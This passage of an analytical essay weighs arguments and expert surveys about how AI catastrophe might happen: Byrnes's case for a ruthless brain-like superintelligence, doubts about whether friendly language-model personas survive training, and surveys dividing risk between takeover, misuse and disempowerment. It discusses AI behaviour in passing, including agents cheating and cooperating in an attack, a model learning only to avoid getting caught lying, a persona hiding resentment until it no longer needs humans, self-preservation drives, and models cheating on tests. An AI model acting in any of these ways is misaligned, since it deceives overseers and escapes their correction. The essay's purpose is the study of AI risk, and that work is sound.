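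If Byrnes is right about where a model's behaviour comes from, these agents are better evidence about later systems than a friendly conversation is. He expects imitation, the main source of the friendliness, to matter less as AI improves, and training for results, the source of much of the cheating, to matter more. The cooperation between agents is evidence against imitation mattering less, because it suggests that human habits can survive a good deal of training for results, although in this case those habits helped the attack.

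### Byrnes's case for a different kind of AI

Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become superintelligent at all. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* and its sequel has four premises:

1. The human brain shows that a fairly simple learning algorithm can produce general intelligence.
2. Language models don't have this algorithm, and adding to them won't supply it.
3. An AI that has it will need little computing power, and little further work to become superintelligent.
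4. Such an AI will be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

For the first premise, Byrnes points to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks it starts out almost random and learns nearly everything it knows. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the human genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that same design later invented farming, science and computers. This is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but not that anyone will find it soon. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that modern language models took many years of research to develop, even though a 30-page guide could explain much of how one works, and that the brain looked much more complicated.

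In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes supports the second premise with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. Humans, given a similar amount of time and no outside help, invented writing, mathematics and industry. Byrnes thinks today's language models never could, because they would need a way to decide which of their new ideas to learn from. If they learned whatever seemed right to them, their mistakes would accumulate. If they kept the ideas that got results, then over the centuries results would shape their thinking more and human writing would shape it less.

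AI developers disagree about how serious this limitation is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of lasting learning a "huge huge problem", and that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic had evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. A solution would refute part of the second premise, but it might not make today's evidence more relevant. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that the ability to keep learning would then come from the program that selects data and updates the network, not from imitating people.

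The third premise depends on a contrast between copying and discovery. Imitation quickly gives a language model much of what people know, but no clear way to go far beyond it. Byrnes compares a brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and Go and learned by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but making it far better than any human then takes little extra work. He therefore guesses that a brain-like AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions in the scenario *AI 2027*. This might take two years or happen within a single training run. In that case, people would have almost no chance to watch how the new kind of AI behaved before it was able to take over.

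For the fourth premise, Byrnes imagines seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and what queueing leads to, but this gives them no reason to join the queue unless they already want ice cream. Most people would also feel sorry for Ahmed if he looked sad, or want to do what others are doing, because evolution gave them social instincts. A brain-like AI would have only the drives that its programmers put in its reward function. An AI rewarded for making people happy might drug them, and one punished for lying might learn only to avoid getting caught.

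An obvious objection is that humans also learn from rewards, and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and he studies social instincts in the hope that programmers can reproduce them. His fourth premise is therefore about what developers will know, and choose to use, when they build such an AI. The brain offers some hope that social instincts can be reproduced, because they also have to fit in the genome, which limits how complicated they can be. But a company could profit from copying the brain's ability to learn without making the effort to copy its social instincts.

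Byrnes also has an argument that doesn't depend on the second premise. Either language models keep relying on imitation and never reach superintelligence, or developers rebuild them to find whatever actions get results. He thinks any superintelligence would be ruthless by default in both cases, so the friendliness of today's models is little evidence of how it would behave.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an AI that seeks results will be ruthless. One commenter pointed out that people also invent things by seeking results, but their social instincts restrain them. A model that had learned something like those instincts from human writing might use them when deciding which new ideas to keep, though the commenter suspected that developers would probably make such a model ruthless by accident. The risk also depends on which results developers reward. An AI rewarded by a program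 that checks mathematical proofs has little to gain from manipulating people unless the program has flaws, whereas an AI that runs a company can gain a great deal from it.

### Whether language models would shape their successor

If language models reached superintelligence first, it would not depend on anyone discovering the brain's algorithm. Byrnes says he could be wrong about the limits of language models and encourages others to prepare for that possibility.

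Language models might also discover their successor. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that they would presumably have to surpass human researchers first. People would by then have very capable language models, which might help test the new AI or defend against it. Byrnes expects language models to be useful research tools, like search engines, but not to make the discovery by themselves. He adds that even if they did, somebody would still have to work out how to control the new AI.

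The new kind of AI might not be so different from language models. Developers could combine it with a language model or train it partly by imitation, as a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested, and its abilities would then probably grow more gradually. The combined system might inherit some of the language model's human habits and some of its limits, which would give people more time. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff requires a bottleneck that lets a new AI become impressive but stops it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. That is limited evidence that no bottleneck exists, because AI researchers have often failed to foresee which part of a problem would be hard.

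Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates how long a successor might take. It uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, by which something that has lasted for *a* years has this probability of lasting at least *t* more:

P(at least *t* more years) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer, the design behind language models, appeared nine years before the essay. The rule therefore gives a 50 per cent chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. If we count from the rise of deep learning in 2010 instead, the rule gives a 25 per cent chance within about five years.

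These dates are close to many forecasts for language models themselves, so the need for a new kind of AI isn't a good reason to relax. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. It ranges from a 25 per cent chance within eight months, counting from the reasoning models of 2024, to more than 20 years, counting from the neural networks of the 1950s. The essay also expects a new design to start where language models stop improving and to progress at about the same rate, a much gentler change than Byrnes predicts.

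### Whether a friendly persona would survive

Even if superintelligence comes from language models, today's friendly personas may not last. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that a model like Claude has learned to play a kind character, but argues that the character would still fail. A persona can influence a model's plans both when the model proposes them and when it chooses between them. For example, a friendly robot making coffee won't think of kicking a baby out of its way, and would reject the plan if it did. But a superintelligence would face choices that no human writer has described. The post illustrates this with invented words, asking what Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge".

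People would also face new choices if they became much more intelligent, but according to the post, they would probably develop their values in a human way. A language model would instead become that intelligent by working through an enormous number of programming and mathematics problems. The post compares this to giving a person heroin for right answers and electric shocks for wrong ones, and suggests that probably nobody would choose to grow up like that. The model might start with human values and still end up with values that humans would hate.

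One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no benevolent superintelligence to copy. Whether they kept their values would depend on how they enhanced themselves, so it isn't fair to compare a language model's training with an ideal human development that nobody has described.

Another commenter objected that a model wouldn't suddenly notice that it was superintelligent and have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. Developers would alternate between training its abilities and training its character, and the motives they had strengthened would mostly persist. The danger would be a character that had never been sincere, such as one that hid its resentment of its work until it no longer had to care what humans thought.

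This is a good reason to expect no sudden break, but values can also change gradually. Suppose a model goes through 20 rounds of training on its way to superintelligence, and each round has an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving the values that matter. The chance that they survive all 20 rounds is 82 per cent (0.99²⁰). At 95 per cent a round, it is 36 per cent. Developers could improve these odds by noticing and repairing the damage after each round, which would be hardest with a character that had learned to hide it.

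Uncertainty about the kind of AI compounds with uncertainty about its training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 70 per cent chance that the decisive system will develop from language models, and a 60 per cent chance that, if it does, its motives will resemble those of today's models. The chance that today's evidence applies to that system is then 42 per cent. The probability of seeing friendly models if the world is dangerous becomes 0.42 × 0.1 + 0.58 × 1 = 0.62, and seeing them lowers the probability of danger only from 50 to 38 per cent.

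The resemblance should be closer for systems only slightly more capable than today's. A commenter on the persona post therefore suggested that developers need a persona to last only until AI can do safety research as well as people, rather than all the way to superintelligence, because the AI could then help with the later steps. Byrnes thinks this would fail with a brain-like AI, because by the time it could do useful safety research, inventing superintelligence would be easier for it. The plan is more plausible with language models, but people would have to check the research of a system that might have learned to cheat on its tests.

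## How researchers divide the probability among pathways

If these arguments about language models are right, researchers should now assign a smaller share of the probability of catastrophe to sudden takeover by a seed AI than they once did. The best record of their earlier views is from August 2020, a few months after GPT-3 and more than two years before ChatGPT. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that each of five scenarios had occurred, with a further option for "other scenarios".

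### Five scenarios in 2020

| Scenario | What happens | Nearest pathway |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Seed AI takeover |
| Influence-seeking (Christiano, 2019) | Many AIs that have accidentally learned to seek influence take all of it from humans | Takeover by language-model systems |
| Easy-to-measure goals (Christiano, 2019) | AIs pursue the wrong goals, and people permanently lose some influence | Gradual disempowerment |
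| War | Humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without AI | Partly misuse |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe in some other way | Misuse |

In Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the median share of the probability was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". The superintelligence scenario had received far more attention than the rest, but respondents didn't consider it clearly more probable.

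Although the medians are similar, respondents disagreed a great deal. Almost two-thirds gave at least three of the options 10 per cent or less, yet at least one respondent gave each scenario 70 per cent or more. Answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the average difference would have been about 28 points. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

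Some of the disagreement was between people in different jobs. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on the full, unpublished paper, reports that people in policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried more about AI with the wrong goals. The difference was roughly 15 versus 10 per cent. The essay also reports that the group's median probability of any AI catastrophe was about 10 per cent. A respondent who gave that answer and assigned one scenario 12.5 per cent of the risk would therefore put that scenario's absolute probability at 1.25 per cent.

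By 2020, 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. ChatGPT can't have caused this, though early language models may have contributed. Respondents also had more scenarios to choose from, because most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years. Carlier and colleagues note that respondents may have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first, without finding a sudden takeoff any less plausible.

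The survey's definitions make the shares harder to interpret. Carlier and colleagues warned that the scenarios could overlap, and their definition of an AI catastrophe included any existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have prevented. A reader noticed that this covers a nuclear war that a safe AI would have stopped if somebody had built it in time. The survey's designers said they had meant to include such cases but should have told respondents.

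The superintelligence scenario covers both a seed AI and a language model that suddenly improves itself. If respondents gave the same answers today, they might still believe in a seed AI, or they might now expect the same scenario with a language model instead.

### Interviews after ChatGPT

Takeover by a misaligned AI was still the most common story of AI catastrophe after ChatGPT. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published online by the research organization FAR.AI, describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted the takeover story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it.

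Seven interviewees thought that the first human-level AI would be broadly similar to GPT-4, with improvements, while four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan recalled that many people had expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo when that was the exciting breakthrough, and suggested that they might be making the same mistake with language models. Four interviewees thought a sudden takeoff likely and only one called it unlikely, so expecting AI to develop from language models didn't stop people from expecting one.

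Alex Turner's view of the pathways is the clearest example of one that depended on language models. He argued that the models had not turned out to be "literal genies", because he can usually get the program he has in mind by asking for it in a few words. He still thought an AI might take over, but only if a person asked it to, and gave the example of North Korea using AI to kill Americans.

Others were more worried about a loss of human influence. Nora Belrose put the probability of AI takeover at about 1 per cent, but that of permanent extreme inequality at about 5 per cent. Filan imagined an economy that AIs could run almost without people, who would end up confined to something like a wildlife preserve in Australia. Richard Ngo expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur, which would make it harder to divide the probability between them.

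The interviews can't establish how common these views were. McLean didn't discuss every topic with everyone, so although seven interviewees accepted the takeover story, the other ten didn't necessarily doubt it. All 17 already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. The sample probably understates support for the classic story, because its best-known defenders are at MIRI and nobody from there was available.

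### Misuse against misalignment

In a larger study from late 2025, experts were roughly as worried about misuse as about misalignment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers between rounds. The experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 from each of 24 risks, first if nobody took new precautions and then if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

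| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% |

These figures are not shares of the probability of an AI catastrophe as defined at the start, because the threshold for catastrophic harm was lower, at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A single hurricane can cause losses that large. The categories also overlap, since "dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. The differences between the figures are unreliable too, because the 95 per cent ranges overlap, at 15 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and 12 to 25 per cent for concentration of power. The experts also rated only risks in their own areas, so the figures for different risks come from different people.

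A survey from February 2026 seems to show a stronger turn towards misuse. The organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to direct more resources to work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), work on human takeover averaged +0.78 and work on misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

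Someone can think a danger is the most probable one and still want fewer resources devoted to it. Suppose that misaligned takeover has a probability of 15 per cent and 500 people working on it, while human takeover has a probability of 5 per cent and 20 people. If each doubling of staff removes the same fraction of a risk, the benefit of one extra person is proportional to the probability divided by the number of staff. That is 15/500 = 0.03 for misaligned takeover and 5/20 = 0.25 for human takeover, so an extra person would do about eight times as much good working on human takeover, even though it is only a third as probable. These numbers are invented, but respondents who thought human takeover was neglected could have reasoned this way.

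The slight lean against work on misaligned takeover also came almost entirely from people who expected artificial general intelligence after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more such work. The average therefore partly depends on how many people with each timeline attended.

Jan Kulveit, who led the paper on gradual disempowerment, criticized the survey more fundamentally. He argued that the organizers had selected attendees partly for views close to their own, and that widely read memos from prominent members of the group had promoted human takeover as a priority. In his view, this made the results look like agreement among leaders of the field, although he thought the group represented perhaps 30 per cent of the field's thinking. He also found the question confusing, since some people may have voted to expand everything while others assumed a fixed budget.

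An organizer replied that attendees had voted the memos up, and that many had probably answered before reading them. This makes it less likely that the memos caused the result, but it doesn't answer the objection about who attended. Another commenter named several groups with distinct views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. One attendee thought that about half of those groups were decently represented.

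### Which premises divide people

Surveys of people's assumptions about AI help explain why language models haven't produced agreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, one in which AI is a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off if it misbehaves, and another in which it is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

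| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always switch off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups nearly agree about self-preservation drives, but disagree strongly about whether an off switch would deal with them. They also disagree about whether existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence, which only 27 per cent of all respondents thought possible. Anyone who rejects that possibility has little reason to treat the behaviour of language models as evidence about a later takeover. These answers date from early 2025 at the latest, so recent progress may have changed some minds.

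Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent thought people could always switch AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to learn such terms. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read, chosen at random, and none of the texts clearly changed participants' opinions. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and the roughly ten safety researchers came mostly from a single fellowship.

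Public arguments show a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises behind what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. It compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find root disagreements, those that would remain if the two sides settled all the others. About 40 per cent of these concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values. Present facts made up 39 per cent of the premises, about twice their share of the root disagreements.

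The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he thinks many good AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy replies that people would get no second chance after an existential failure. The gradual, public improvement of language models somewhat supports LeCun's first point, but it provides little evidence about whether people could recover from a failure of much more powerful AI.

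Koçak and colleagues don't compare rival pathways, so someone who fears a coup and someone who fears a misaligned AI would both count as pessimists, even if they agreed only on the total risk. The study's language models also had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76 per cent of the conclusions, so some disagreements may depend on how the models interpreted a speaker. Still, the result helps explain why two people can agree on every fact about language models yet revise their estimates differently.

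### Why the results don't form a series

Plotting these results on one graph would be misleading, because a change in the answers could come entirely from the change in questions. Carlier and colleagues asked which scenario had caused a catastrophe, McLean asked for the most likely story, Saeri and colleagues asked about much smaller disasters, and the summit's organizers asked about resources.

Even if two surveys ask identical questions, a different mix of respondents could produce an apparent shift. Suppose policy researchers give misuse 15 per cent and technical researchers give it 10 per cent. If the proportion of policy researchers in the sample rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the average share rises from 11.5 to 13 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

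Selection can have a much larger effect on estimates of total risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard University a question adapted from one AI Impacts put to AI researchers in 2023. The audience's median answer before the event was around 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers. The surveys also differed in wording and date, but people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are probably unusually worried about it.

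### What a repeat survey would have to ask

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2020 survey, or any other regular survey that asks researchers how they divide the risk among pathways. AI Impacts asks AI researchers about extinction and disempowerment, but not how they would happen. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, criticized this omission in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel divides the risk by the speed of progress, not by pathway. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which builds the total risk from four component probabilities, found no expert estimates of any of them.

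A useful survey would ask the same people the same questions every year or two, and add a new random sample each time to check whether those who keep responding are unusual. It would ask for both the total probability of catastrophe and each pathway's share of it. Respondents would assign each catastrophe to one pathway, according to the event that made it irreversible. They would also say how fast the takeoff was and whether the AI had developed from language models, so that a sudden takeover by a language model would no longer be confused with one by a seed AI.

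Repeating the survey wouldn't by itself show that language models caused a change, since respondents would also have seen wars, elections and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers could therefore ask for two sets of shares, one for catastrophes involving AI developed from language models and one for catastrophes involving other kinds of AI. Suppose a respondent gives misuse 30 per cent of the first set and 10 per cent of the second. If they raise the probability that a catastrophe would involve language-model systems from 30 to 70 per cent, the overall share of misuse rises from 16 to 24 per cent (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10, then 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10). Any further rise would have to come from new beliefs about how dangerous misuse is with a given kind of AI.
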